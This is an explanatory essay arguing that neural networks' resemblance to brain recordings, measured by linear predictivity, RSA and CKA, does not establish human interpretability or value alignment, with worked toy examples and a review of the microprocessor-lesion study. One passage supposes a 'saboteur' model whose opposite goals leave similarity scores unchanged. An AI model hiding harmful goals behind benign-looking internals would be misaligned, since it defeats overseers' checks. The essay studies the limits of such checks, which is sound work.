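# Why brain-likeness does not imply human interpretability or alignment

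## The inference from brain-like to understandable to aligned

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple numerical elements. Training adjusts the connections between these elements until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Neuroscientists have compared activity inside these networks with brain recordings from people and animals exposed to the same photographs or texts. They have often found a marked resemblance, mostly in networks that nobody had designed to resemble a brain.

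The finding can lead to a two-step inference. The first step is that people can understand the network because it resembles a brain. The second is that it shares people's values because they can understand it or because it thinks as they do. AI safety researchers would benefit greatly if both steps were valid, because a brain-likeness score is fairly easy to compute, while understanding and shared values are hard to establish by any method. Few writers assert both steps, and most assert only one, usually with qualifications.

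### Measuring resemblance

A unit in a network is one artificial neuron, and its activity in response to a given input is a single number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture. One unit sometimes represents a feature, but often a pattern across many units does, which is why Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) describes features as directions in the space of unit activity. Curve detectors are a simple case of a feature common to networks and brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that researchers had already found them in the visual cortex of animals.

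Brain recordings vary in detail. An electrode beside a neuron picks up the electrical pulses that the neuron fires. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen from outside the skull, so each number it yields pools the activity of a great many neurons. Both methods give a list of numbers for each picture or sentence, which experimenters can compare with the list of the model's unit activities for the same input. Most studies compare the lists in one of two ways.

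*Linear predictivity* is a test of prediction. Suppose a researcher shows a thousand pictures to a monkey and to a network. On eight hundred of them, a computer finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the network's units as close as possible to the response at one site in the monkey's brain. The score comes from the remaining two hundred, which played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the responses}}, \qquad \text{prediction}_i = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

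Here $x_{ij}$ is the activity of unit $j$ in response to picture $i$, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ come from the fitting. The variance is the average squared distance of the recorded responses from their own average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the weighted sum did no better than guessing the average every time.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) needs no fitting. For every pair of pictures, the researcher computes how far apart the two responses lie, once in the network and once in the brain. With $n$ pictures, each system yields $n(n-1)/2$ distances, and the score is the correlation between the two tables:

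$$\text{RSA} = \rho\,(D_{\text{network}},\, D_{\text{brain}})$$

Suppose a network's distances between pictures of a cat, a dog and a car are 2 for cat and dog, 9 for cat and car, and 8 for dog and car, and the brain's are 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2. The correlation between the two sets of distances is about 0.97, and calculating it doesn't require matching units to neurons. The method works equally well on people's ratings of how similar two things are. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses the same formula with similarity judgements from people and language models.

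Linear predictivity and RSA can disagree about the same network. The fitted weights in linear predictivity can ignore units that don't help, so a network scores well if the brain's signal is present somewhere in it. Plain RSA includes every unit without reweighting.

### A lock, a burglar and a dog

*Representational alignment* is agreement between two systems in how their internal activity arranges the same inputs. The inference goes from this property to two others. *Mechanistic legibility* is how far a person can work out, from a system's parts and their interactions, how it computes what it does. *Value alignment* is agreement between what a system pursues or favours and what the people concerned want or ought to want.

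Brain-likeness, interpretability and alignment can each occur without the other two, as a lock, a burglar and a dog illustrate. A locksmith can take a lock apart and explain why one key turns it and another does not, but the lock holds nothing like the owner's idea of who belongs in the house, and it opens for a thief with a stolen key. A burglar groups the contents of the house almost exactly as the owner does, with jewellery close to cash and passports and far from crockery, so a representational similarity analysis (RSA) of the two would give a high score. But the burglar wants to steal the jewellery, and no one can trace from the neurons how that plan formed. The family dog wants what the owner wants, which is to keep the family safe and strangers out, but it sorts visitors largely by smell, and its brain is as hard to interpret as the burglar's.

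Value alignment has the least settled definition of the three. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that work on the subject "rarely makes an effort to define values". A review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), describes alignment as people and machines interacting in ways that support "multiple competing dynamic human values", which explains why the target changes more than it defines one. The phrase "want or ought to want" is meant to leave that dispute open, and the burglar would not be aligned however it was settled.

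### Two readings of "imply"

The claim that brain-likeness implies legibility can mean that people can understand every brain-like network. The human brain is a counterexample, because neuroscientists cannot yet explain most of what it does. It also shows that brain-likeness does not guarantee alignment, since some people harm others.

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains because an experimenter can read every unit and connection and rerun any input. This is true whether or not the network is brain-like, so restricting the claim to artificial networks gives no reason to think that resembling a brain makes a network easier to understand.

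The other reading is about evidence. Brain-likeness supports legibility if

$$P(\text{legible} \mid \text{brain-like}) > P(\text{legible} \mid \text{not brain-like})$$

and likewise for value alignment. No single counterexample touches a claim of this form, and no single success establishes it. It needs a range of networks that differ in brain-likeness, a separate measure of how well people understand them, and some control for whatever else varies along with both. Competence is the obvious suspect. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 630 language and vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, and better-performing models corresponded more closely to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. Anyone who found brain-like networks easier to read would have to compare networks of equal competence before giving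 the resemblance the credit.

Evidential support also need not pass from the first step of a chain to the last. Among warm-blooded animals, learning that a creature is a bat raises the chance that it flies, and learning that a creature flies raises the chance that it lays eggs, but bats do not lay eggs. Similarly, brain-likeness could make legibility more probable, and legibility could make value alignment more probable, while brain-likeness had no effect on the probability of value alignment or even lowered it. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that brain-likeness makes value alignment more probable. Whether brain-likeness raises the probability of legibility or value alignment, and by how much, remains an open question.

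### The argument from the human case

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for looking to the brain. It starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents capable of general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world fairly safely, grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The paper attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. It argues that evolution strongly constrained human behaviour so that people could learn from a society and take part in it, and it calls the result "natural alignment". If researchers found out what these constraints are and how the brain implements them, they might build the same constraints into machines. The machines would then have a "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with".

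The argument has real force as an existence proof. Humans are the only generally intelligent systems with a long record, and that record includes laws, institutions and much ordinary decency. It also includes warfare, systematic bias and favouritism towards one's own group, which the roadmap lists in a box headed "Are Humans Safe?". The roadmap grants that naive copying would reproduce "both our strengths and weaknesses", and proposes copying selectively, to keep strengths such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation without the known pitfalls.

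Given that concession, safety depends on which properties of the brain someone chooses to copy, not on overall resemblance. The chooser must already understand those properties well enough to pick them out. Understanding therefore has to come before the safe brain-like machine, whereas the popular chain puts it afterwards.

The roadmap also summarises a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that illustrates the gap between representations and values. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and by a rough estimate makes up 96 per cent of the brain, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world from scratch during life. The steering subsystem supplies the innate drives from which all human goals ultimately come. If Byrnes is right, a network could match the visual or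 language areas of the cortex perfectly and the match would not show what goals the network has, because the brain recordings would not come from the steering subsystem. Byrnes would rather reverse-engineer the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in machines.

The roadmap is more tentative about legibility. It argues that neuroscientists and AI researchers face much the same problem, because both study complex systems that evolution or training shaped for performance rather than transparency, and that the tools of one field should therefore serve the other. This is a claim about tools, and the results were discouraging when researchers tried such tools on a microprocessor that engineers fully understand. The roadmap also observes that brains keep neurons with similar responses close together and divide work among regions, which "might facilitate interpretation",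 and it recommends building networks that are modular, sparse and spatially organised.

This is a sensible engineering idea, but it relies on a network resembling the brain in its layout, which linear predictivity and RSA don't measure. Shuffling the positions of all the units in a layer changes neither score. A network may therefore score as highly brain-like on the usual measures and still lack the trait that was supposed to help people understand it. The review itself states that many of the approaches it covers "remain speculative".

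### The argument from convergence

Another argument is that anything that models the world well will end up with similar categories, because the world itself has a structure. This would apply to both brains and networks, so the argument does not depend on anything special about the human brain.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks should converge towards the same representation as they become larger and more general. Each task a network must perform rules out some ways of representing its inputs, so the more tasks it has, the fewer representations work for all of them. A large network is also more likely than a small one to be able to reach a representation that works for all its tasks. Huh and colleagues take the shared representation to be a statistical model of reality. To test for convergence, they listed each input's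 nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many the lists had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching photographs.

Huh and colleagues write that "the fundamental problem faced by brains and machines is the same", namely to extract the structure in images, text and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explicitly adds brain activity as another projection of the reality behind pictures and words.

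The step from shared categories to understanding and goals appears in discussions of a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a few numbers can summarise most of what matters about a thing at a distance, such as a wheel's shape and rotation rather than the position of every atom in it. It also holds that many kinds of mind will converge on the same summaries, and that human concepts are roughly those summaries. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* comes about as close as any text to making the whole inference. It argues that if superintelligent systems use roughly human concepts, there is "no fundamental barrier to doing mechanistic interpretability" on them (reverse-engineering them into terms people can follow) "and maybe even editing their goals to be human-compatible".

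On this account, people first read the system and then change it; having human concepts does not by itself give the system human goals. The same text says that human values may be natural abstractions "if we are lucky", but that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, probably is not one. Some of the general optimism also draws on biology. A *Book Review* of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits reports that evolved systems contain structure humans can understand.

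There is less convergence than the early measurements suggested. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores tend to rise with the size of the networks. As *The Platonic Brain* (2026) summarises their result, correcting for this largely removes the agreement in overall geometry, but agreement about nearest neighbours persists. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained connections resembled one another more than trained ones did (0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity score), so a good part of the resemblance among language models comes from their shared design. Shared design cannot explain a resemblance to brains, however, because brains are built quite differently. The agreement about neighbours is also useful, since knowing that a network puts dogs next to cats is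 some help to a person trying to interpret it.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) accepts that networks resemble brains but offers another explanation. It argues that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they share constraints, including senses, surroundings, resources and goals. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers because it needs them, and a bigger brain and more data would not make its representations human. On this view, researchers can use a high brain score to infer which constraints a network shares with people. A network that labels photographs shares similar visual input and perhaps the need to tell objects apart, but not hunger, kinship or reputation, which are likelier sources of values.

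Even complete convergence between two systems would not guarantee that people could understand them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Xeno-Interpretability* that "convergence does not imply human interpretability". Two systems may settle on the same internal distinction while people have no concept that expresses it. An experimenter could locate the distinction, switch it on and off, and measure the effects on behaviour, but still be unable to say what it distinguishes. This is true even if one of the systems is a human brain. People recognise faces easily but cannot report the distinctions they use to do it.

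The 2026 essay *An Ontology of Representations* raises a different objection to the hope that interpretability becomes "a matter of reading off a shared map". All the data that networks learn from have passed through human cameras, instruments and selections, so networks may converge on the human-scale world as people record it rather than on reality itself. This is a strong objection to the metaphysical claim that networks converge on reality, but it partly supports the practical hope for interpretability, because a network trained on human records is more likely to have categories that humans recognise. Problems would arise where a system's data or abilities went beyond those records.

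### One word for two properties

Researchers use "alignment" for both agreement between representations and agreement between values, which makes it easy to move from one meaning to the other without noticing. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025), for example, groups legibility, representations and values under the same term. It describes the field's aim as getting models to conform to "human preferences and expectations". It then divides the field into behavioural approaches, which examine inputs and outputs, and representational approaches, which check whether a model's internal activity matches "a set of expectations and preferences". It calls mechanistic interpretability "the study of representational alignment at its most granular scale".

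Reis and La Cava illustrate a representational check by saying that a model's internal activity for "bicycle" should be closer to that for "unicycle" than to that for "giraffe". A model that passes is aligned in the sense that its arrangement of vehicles and animals matches the human one. It may still not be aligned in the sense of conforming to human preferences, since a burglar arranges bicycles and giraffes the same way as anyone else. Inferring the second kind of alignment from the first depends on changing the meaning of "aligned" partway through the argument. Reis and La Cava do not make this inference, but readers could still make it because the paper's vocabulary does not rule it out. They warn that representational methods can measure alignment to concepts with little bearing on how a model performs, and they want behavioural tests as well.

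Other researchers distinguish the terms and make a testable claim. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment. They argue that a system that judges similarity as a person does will generalise that person's feedback in the right direction. After a reprimand for stealing candy, for example, it should also avoid other acts that the person considers similar. They also think that people can better understand what such systems learn, which is a version of the step from brain-like to understandable.

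*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) goes further and makes agreement about representations a precondition: "Value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment." But a system can meet this precondition and still pursue the wrong ends. The dog in the hall is also some evidence that values as simple as keeping the family safe do not strictly require such agreement. It is much harder to see how a system could serve subtler values, such as fairness or honesty, without drawing roughly the distinctions that people draw.

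## What a similarity score leaves undetermined

Two networks can get the same score on linear predictivity or RSA and still differ in how easily people can interpret them or in their goals. A system with two units is enough to show this.

Suppose a brain region tracks two features of a scene. Feature $a$ is 1 when a person is in danger and 0 otherwise. Feature $b$ is 1 when a red light is on and 0 otherwise. The brain has one unit for each feature. An artificial network also has two units, but each one mixes the features:

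$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Scene | Brain units $(a, b)$ | Model units $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Danger only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Red light only | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

### A perfect score with mixed units

Linear prediction is perfect in both directions. The formulas above give the model's units as weighted sums of the brain's, and the brain's units are likewise weighted sums of the model's, with $a = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Weights fitted on any three of the scenes also predict the held-out fourth exactly.

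The distances between scenes also match. In both systems, scenes that differ in one feature are 1 apart and scenes that differ in both are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so RSA with ordinary (Euclidean) distance gives a score of 1. The model's points are the brain's points rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, and neither operation changes the distances. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) gives the general rule that two systems have the same table of Euclidean distances if and only if some combination of rotations, reflections and shifts moves one set of points exactly onto the other.

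However, the brain's units are easier to interpret than the model's. Someone watching the brain's first unit would see it become active whenever a person was in danger, and would soon guess what it represents. The model's unit $u$ responds equally to danger and to a red light, and responds most to both together. Unit $v$ is at zero both when nothing is happening and when a person is in danger under a red light. Working out what these units represent is easy when there are only two features and both are known. It is harder in a real layer, which may have thousands of units and has no known list of features, and infinitely many rotations of that layer would get the same similarity score.

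The designers of these measures wanted them to ignore such mixing. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) recounts one argument for this, which is that the next layer of a network can undo any reversible linear mixing, so the mixing need not affect what the network does. That is a good reason to ignore mixing when asking whether two systems hold the same information, but not when asking whether a person can read them.

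The fitted weights translate the model's units back into the brain's, but this only helps someone who already knows what the brain's units represent. A researcher who didn't know what the two neurons were for would only learn how to convert one unexplained pair of numbers into another.

A rotation can change an RSA score, depending on which distance is used. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA leaves this choice to the analyst. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the most common choice is correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns across units. Computing a correlation subtracts each pattern's average, and that average changes when a rotation mixes the units. Showing this in the example requires a third unit that stays at zero in both systems, because a correlation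 over two units can only be plus or minus 1. It also requires dropping the "neither" scene, because correlations with its flat pattern are undefined. The distance between "danger only" and "red light only" is then 1.5 in the brain and 1 in the model, and the RSA score falls from 1 to 0.91.

This gives little protection, because any rotation that preserves every pattern's average also preserves correlation distance, and a layer of a thousand units has infinitely many such rotations. A more direct check is to limit how many model units the regression may use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) does this for models of visual cortex, on the grounds that two models can make identical predictions while encoding the information in "disparate formats". In the example, limiting the regression to a single model unit lowers the best $R^2$ for predicting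 the danger neuron from 1 to 0.5.

### Whether hard tasks rule out the mixing

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers the strongest argument that such cases are rare in practice. The argument depends on what happens to activity between layers. Many networks replace every negative activity with zero before passing it on, a rule called ReLU. In the example, this changes unit $v$ from −0.71 to 0 when only the red light is on, so $v$ now responds only to danger without a red light. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ gives that response. If the next layer uses $v$, the mixing that left this layer's score unchanged will worsen the match there.

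Yamins and Nayebi turn this into a theorem. Suppose two networks predict each other linearly at two layers in a row. Then every unit whose nonlinear step the task really uses must match one single unit in the other network, apart from a scaling factor. If the layer has $d$ units, and $m$ is the smallest number of such units with which a network of that design can solve the task, then

$$\text{share of units with a one-to-one match} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}$$

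A hard task pushes $m$ towards $d$. Another of their theorems shows that if two networks with no redundant units match at the final layer, they also match at the earlier layers, except in rare special cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that resemblance between brains and networks is probably inevitable, and that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot".

If the assumptions hold, a high linear score is much more informative about individual units than the rotation example suggests. Nobody has yet shown that they hold for brains. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained networks are free of redundant units, and whether learning avoids the special cases. The guarantee also weakens as the match becomes less exact, and real matches with brains are far from exact. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the guarantee does not cover the residual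 stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Even a one-to-one match with neurons makes a network readable only if people know what the neurons do.

### Opposite preferences on the same layer

Suppose the model also has a rule for ranking scenes. A rescuer ranks them by $-a$, computed as $-(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, and so prefers scenes in which nobody is in danger. A saboteur ranks them by $+a$, using the same two units with the signs reversed, so its preferences are the opposite. The two models have identical activity in the layer for every scene, so any score computed from that activity is identical too.

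The same holds for a family of measures that includes centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares tables of similarities instead of distances. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the layer's own activity, so what later parts of the network do with that activity cannot affect the score.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of a target from two systems agree, averaged over many possible targets and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A target might be whether someone is in danger. For a target $z$, the agreement is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the two systems' tables of similarities. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ doesn't change the result, so "in danger" and "out of danger" count as the same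 target. CKA measures what someone could read out of a layer, but the system itself may read out something else or use the same information for the opposite purpose.

The example attaches the goal at the very end, and one could object that this is artificial. Training adjusts every layer, so goals should leave traces in earlier layers, and a score that covered the brain's decision areas as well as its sensory areas would pick up more of them. The objection is partly right, since a network whose goals had nothing to do with danger might never develop feature $a$. In a richer world, the rescuer and the saboteur would also need different information, because the rescuer has to know where the exits are and the saboteur has to know who is watching. Recordings from areas that plan actions could reflect such differences, and they would be better evidence about goals than recordings from visual cortex.

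But the objection doesn't apply to the direction of a preference. Even if the experimenter records the final ranking itself, which is $-a$ in one system and $+a$ in the other, linear regression fits a weight of −1 and predicts perfectly. The distances between scenes are also the same, because changing the sign of every number doesn't change the size of the gaps between them. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems also allow this, since they count two final layers as matching if a one-to-one linear map connects them, and multiplying by −1 is such a map.

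Klabunde and colleagues advise against using representational measures on outputs for a similar reason. A measure that ignores the order of the units treats two classifiers as equivalent even when each is fully confident in a different answer. To tell the rescuer from the saboteur, a researcher has to establish what each output does in the world, for example that one calls an ambulance, and then compare the outputs directly. This tests behaviour, and it would work equally well on a system that did not resemble a brain.

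### High scores for reasons unrelated to mechanism

The examples so far concern perfect scores. Real scores are lower, and several things other than a shared mechanism can raise them.

One is the number of dimensions a model uses. A layer may have thousands of units whose activity rises and falls together, so that it varies in only a few independent ways. *Effective dimensionality* estimates how many:

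$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the activity varies most. With two directions, the effective dimensionality is 2 if their variances are equal and about 1.2 if their variances are 9 and 1.

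A model with hundreds of effective dimensions has more chances than a model with one to include a dimension that helps predict a brain response, and the regression can discard the rest. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested this on 568 network layers, using recordings from 168 sites in a high-level visual area of monkeys that saw 3,200 images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the recordings better, among both trained and untrained networks, and also when they compared only layers at the same depth. They add that high-dimensional networks should predict neural activity better even if the brain's own representations have few dimensions.

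There is evidence on the other side. An earlier comparison of more varied designs found no such relationship among trained networks, though Elmoznino and Bonner reply that effective dimensionality means different things in different designs. High-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories of object, so the extra dimensions were useful. Yamins and Nayebi point out that successive layers tend to match successive visual areas, from early to late, which dimensionality alone would not produce.

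The method of regression matters as well. Most researchers use some form of regularised regression, which limits how freely it can fit the data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large weights. If a model carries the danger signal at a tenth of the usual strength, ordinary regression can recover it with a weight ten times as large, but ridge regression resists doing so. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out the consequences. After training on $p$ images, the prediction error is approximately

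$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) \propto \frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the share of the brain's response that lies along the model's $i$-th direction and $\kappa$ depends on the penalty and on the model's variances. The score is therefore good when the directions that matter to the brain are also the ones along which the model varies most.

Across 516 layers or stages from 32 vision networks, this formula predicted the measured errors closely. It also showed that two models can have the same error when one predicts a few directions badly and the other predicts many slightly wrong. However, trained networks had lower errors than untrained ones mainly because their directions lined up better with the brain's responses. So *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* probably goes too far when it argues that the field has been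 rediscovering "general properties of (linear) regression". But it is right to warn that a regression score is a proxy, and that choosing models for their scores makes it a worse one. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks which predict visual neurons accurately vary dramatically in how well they can generate images that control those neurons, even though sharing a mechanism with the brain should help with both prediction and control.

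The choice of stimuli can also hide differences between a model and a brain. Suppose that in every picture in the stimulus set, a red light is on exactly when someone is in danger. A model with only a red-light unit will then perfectly predict a neuron that responds to danger, and held-out pictures from the same set will not reveal the difference.

Too few stimuli can also inflate a score. If $n$ sentences evoke brain responses that vary in $k$ dimensions, two unrelated arrangements of those sentences have a CKA of about $k/n$. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) used 627 sentences and 128 dimensions, which gives a baseline of about 0.2. Training a language model to match the fMRI responses raised its score from 0.10 to 0.34, but training it on targets that no longer corresponded to the sentences still raised the score to 0.31.

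### Strong features can hide weak ones

Most similarity measures give more weight to features that account for more of the variance in activity, but those features may not matter most. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input perfectly, one simple and one complex. The simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the complex one for about 5 per cent. On RSA, the network looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple feature and very different from those that computed only the complex one.

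Colour is simpler to detect than danger, so suppose the brain represents the red light three times as strongly as the danger. Its units are then $a$ for danger and $3b$ for the red light. Compare it with a model whose only unit represents the red light. The RSA score, using Euclidean distances over the four scenes, is 0.998, although the model carries no information about danger.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores between Models and Brains*, used five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys. For each set, they generated random noise of the same size and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with the recordings. This adjustment involved no neural network and no task. As the score rose, they measured how well a simple decoder could recover the information that mattered for the monkey's task from the adjusted noise.

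In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. The recordings came from the frontal eye field, an area in the front of the brain that helps control where the eyes look. Synthetic data scored near 1 on CKA and ordinary linear regression, yet the decoder identified the cued judgement less accurately from the synthetic data than from the real recordings. Ridge regression failed in the same way at some penalty settings, even when tested on experimental conditions left out of the fitting. The frontal eye field is the kind of area that people who raise the objection about goals recommend studying.

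There was also no safe threshold for the similarity score. For another set of recordings, from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the synthetic data carried most of the task information ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

Cloos and colleagues traced the problem with CKA to its formula, which weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the example, the red light has nine times the variance of the danger signal. By their approximation, replacing the danger signal with noise lowers CKA only from 1 to about 0.99 (81/82). Angular Procrustes, which rotates one system onto the other and measures the remaining difference, falls to about 0.71. A stricter measure therefore helps, but it would still ignore any difference that is only a rotation.

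This is a worst case, because Cloos and colleagues built the data to get high scores, and trained networks are not produced that way. The result shows that a high score does not guarantee that the relevant information is present, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trained network would lack that information.

### Another human brain as the limiting case

Researchers have responded to these problems with stricter comparisons. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) calls for models to resemble the brain in their internal activity as well as their behaviour. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) predicts brain activity from model activity and vice versa, as one would when comparing two animals. Predicting in both directions makes it harder for a model to score well just by having many dimensions, because the surplus dimensions must also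 be predictable from brain activity.

The usual standard for such comparisons is the brain-brain ceiling, the score that one brain gets as a model of another. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this ceiling can be too easy to reach. Two systems may compute the same complex feature in ways that do not predict each other, in which case the ceiling does not reflect that feature. In their simulations, networks that had learned to do only simple tasks matched networks trained on complex tasks better than the complex-task networks matched one another.

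However much the measure improves, a high score cannot guarantee legibility or shared values. Another human brain is as brain-like as anything can be, so any sensible measure must give it the highest score a separate system can get, yet human brains are not guaranteed to be legible or to share values.

An exact copy of a particular person's brain would presumably want what that person wants, at least at first. But a network would have to match that person in every respect that affects what they want, which is much more than reaching the brain-brain ceiling requires. A network at the ceiling can differ from any given person as much as people differ from each other, including in whether they would rescue a stranger. Even an exact copy would be no easier to interpret than the original brain.

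## Neuroscience methods tested on systems whose workings are known

If neuroscientists had good tools for working out how brains compute, the same tools might make a brain-like network understandable. The tools are hard to evaluate on brains alone, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Researchers can instead test a method on a machine that engineers fully understand, and check its results against the known answers, or *ground truth*.

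*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) proposed, half in jest, testing biologists' methods on a system whose workings are known. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and had noticed that thousands of new papers a year seemed to make the subject more confusing. A school mathematics teacher had once recommended trying any approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined a team of biologists repairing an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it was supposed to play music.

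The biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which becomes famous as the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then finds that its radios play well without the metal object but fall silent without a certain piece of graphite. The dispute ends when someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. The two parts are aerials for different wavebands, and the switch selects the waveband. The findings are all true, but none explains how a radio turns waves into sound.

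Lazebnik grants that this approach would sometimes repair the radio, for instance if one part had visibly burnt out. It would fail if several parts were slightly out of tune, because they would look normal and be connected normally. An ordinary repairer could fix such a radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits using standard symbols and quantities, while biologists draw the protein they study with arrows to everything else.

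### The chip and what counts as understanding it

Lazebnik's story of biologists studying a radio was a thought experiment, and its biologists were caricatures. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of it by applying real neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's games console used an almost identical chip. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A simulation built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, a level of detail no one can record in a brain.

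Three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, were used as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play them and had no joystick, so each "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game starting up and drawing images without a player.

Jonas and Kording described beforehand what a satisfying explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Computer science students learn this hierarchy as undergraduates, and a good method would lead someone without that training towards it.

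*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which builds on the radio and chip examples, states the standard more generally, defining reverse engineering as summarising a system's computation faithfully and economically. The simulation of the 6502 is faithful but not economical, because it reproduces everything the chip does without condensing any of it.

### What the methods found

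Jonas and Kording began with the chip's complete wiring diagram, the kind of map that brain mapping aims to produce. In the region around three registers, they used an algorithm to group transistors by their patterns of connection, much as neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types. The groups made some sense. One contained transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, and two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping didn't show what a register is for. Jonas and Kording don't conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since they needed one to build the simulation.

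Neuroscientists also infer what a brain area does from what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to it. On the chip, Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

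The chip came out in 1975, six years before *Donkey Kong*, so none of the 186 transistors can be specific to that game, although the usual reasoning would label some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors do general jobs such as adding. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that has to carry a 1 in a certain place before showing its first picture. Breaking the transistor that handles the carry would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistor is part of an adder and a fourth game might need it too.

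Another standard method is to look for what makes a neuron fire. The chip's nearest equivalent to a neuron firing is a transistor switching from off to on, so Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors switched much more often at particular brightness levels. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern in a neuron would call the neuron "tuned" to brightness. Yet none of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their activity and the screen's brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

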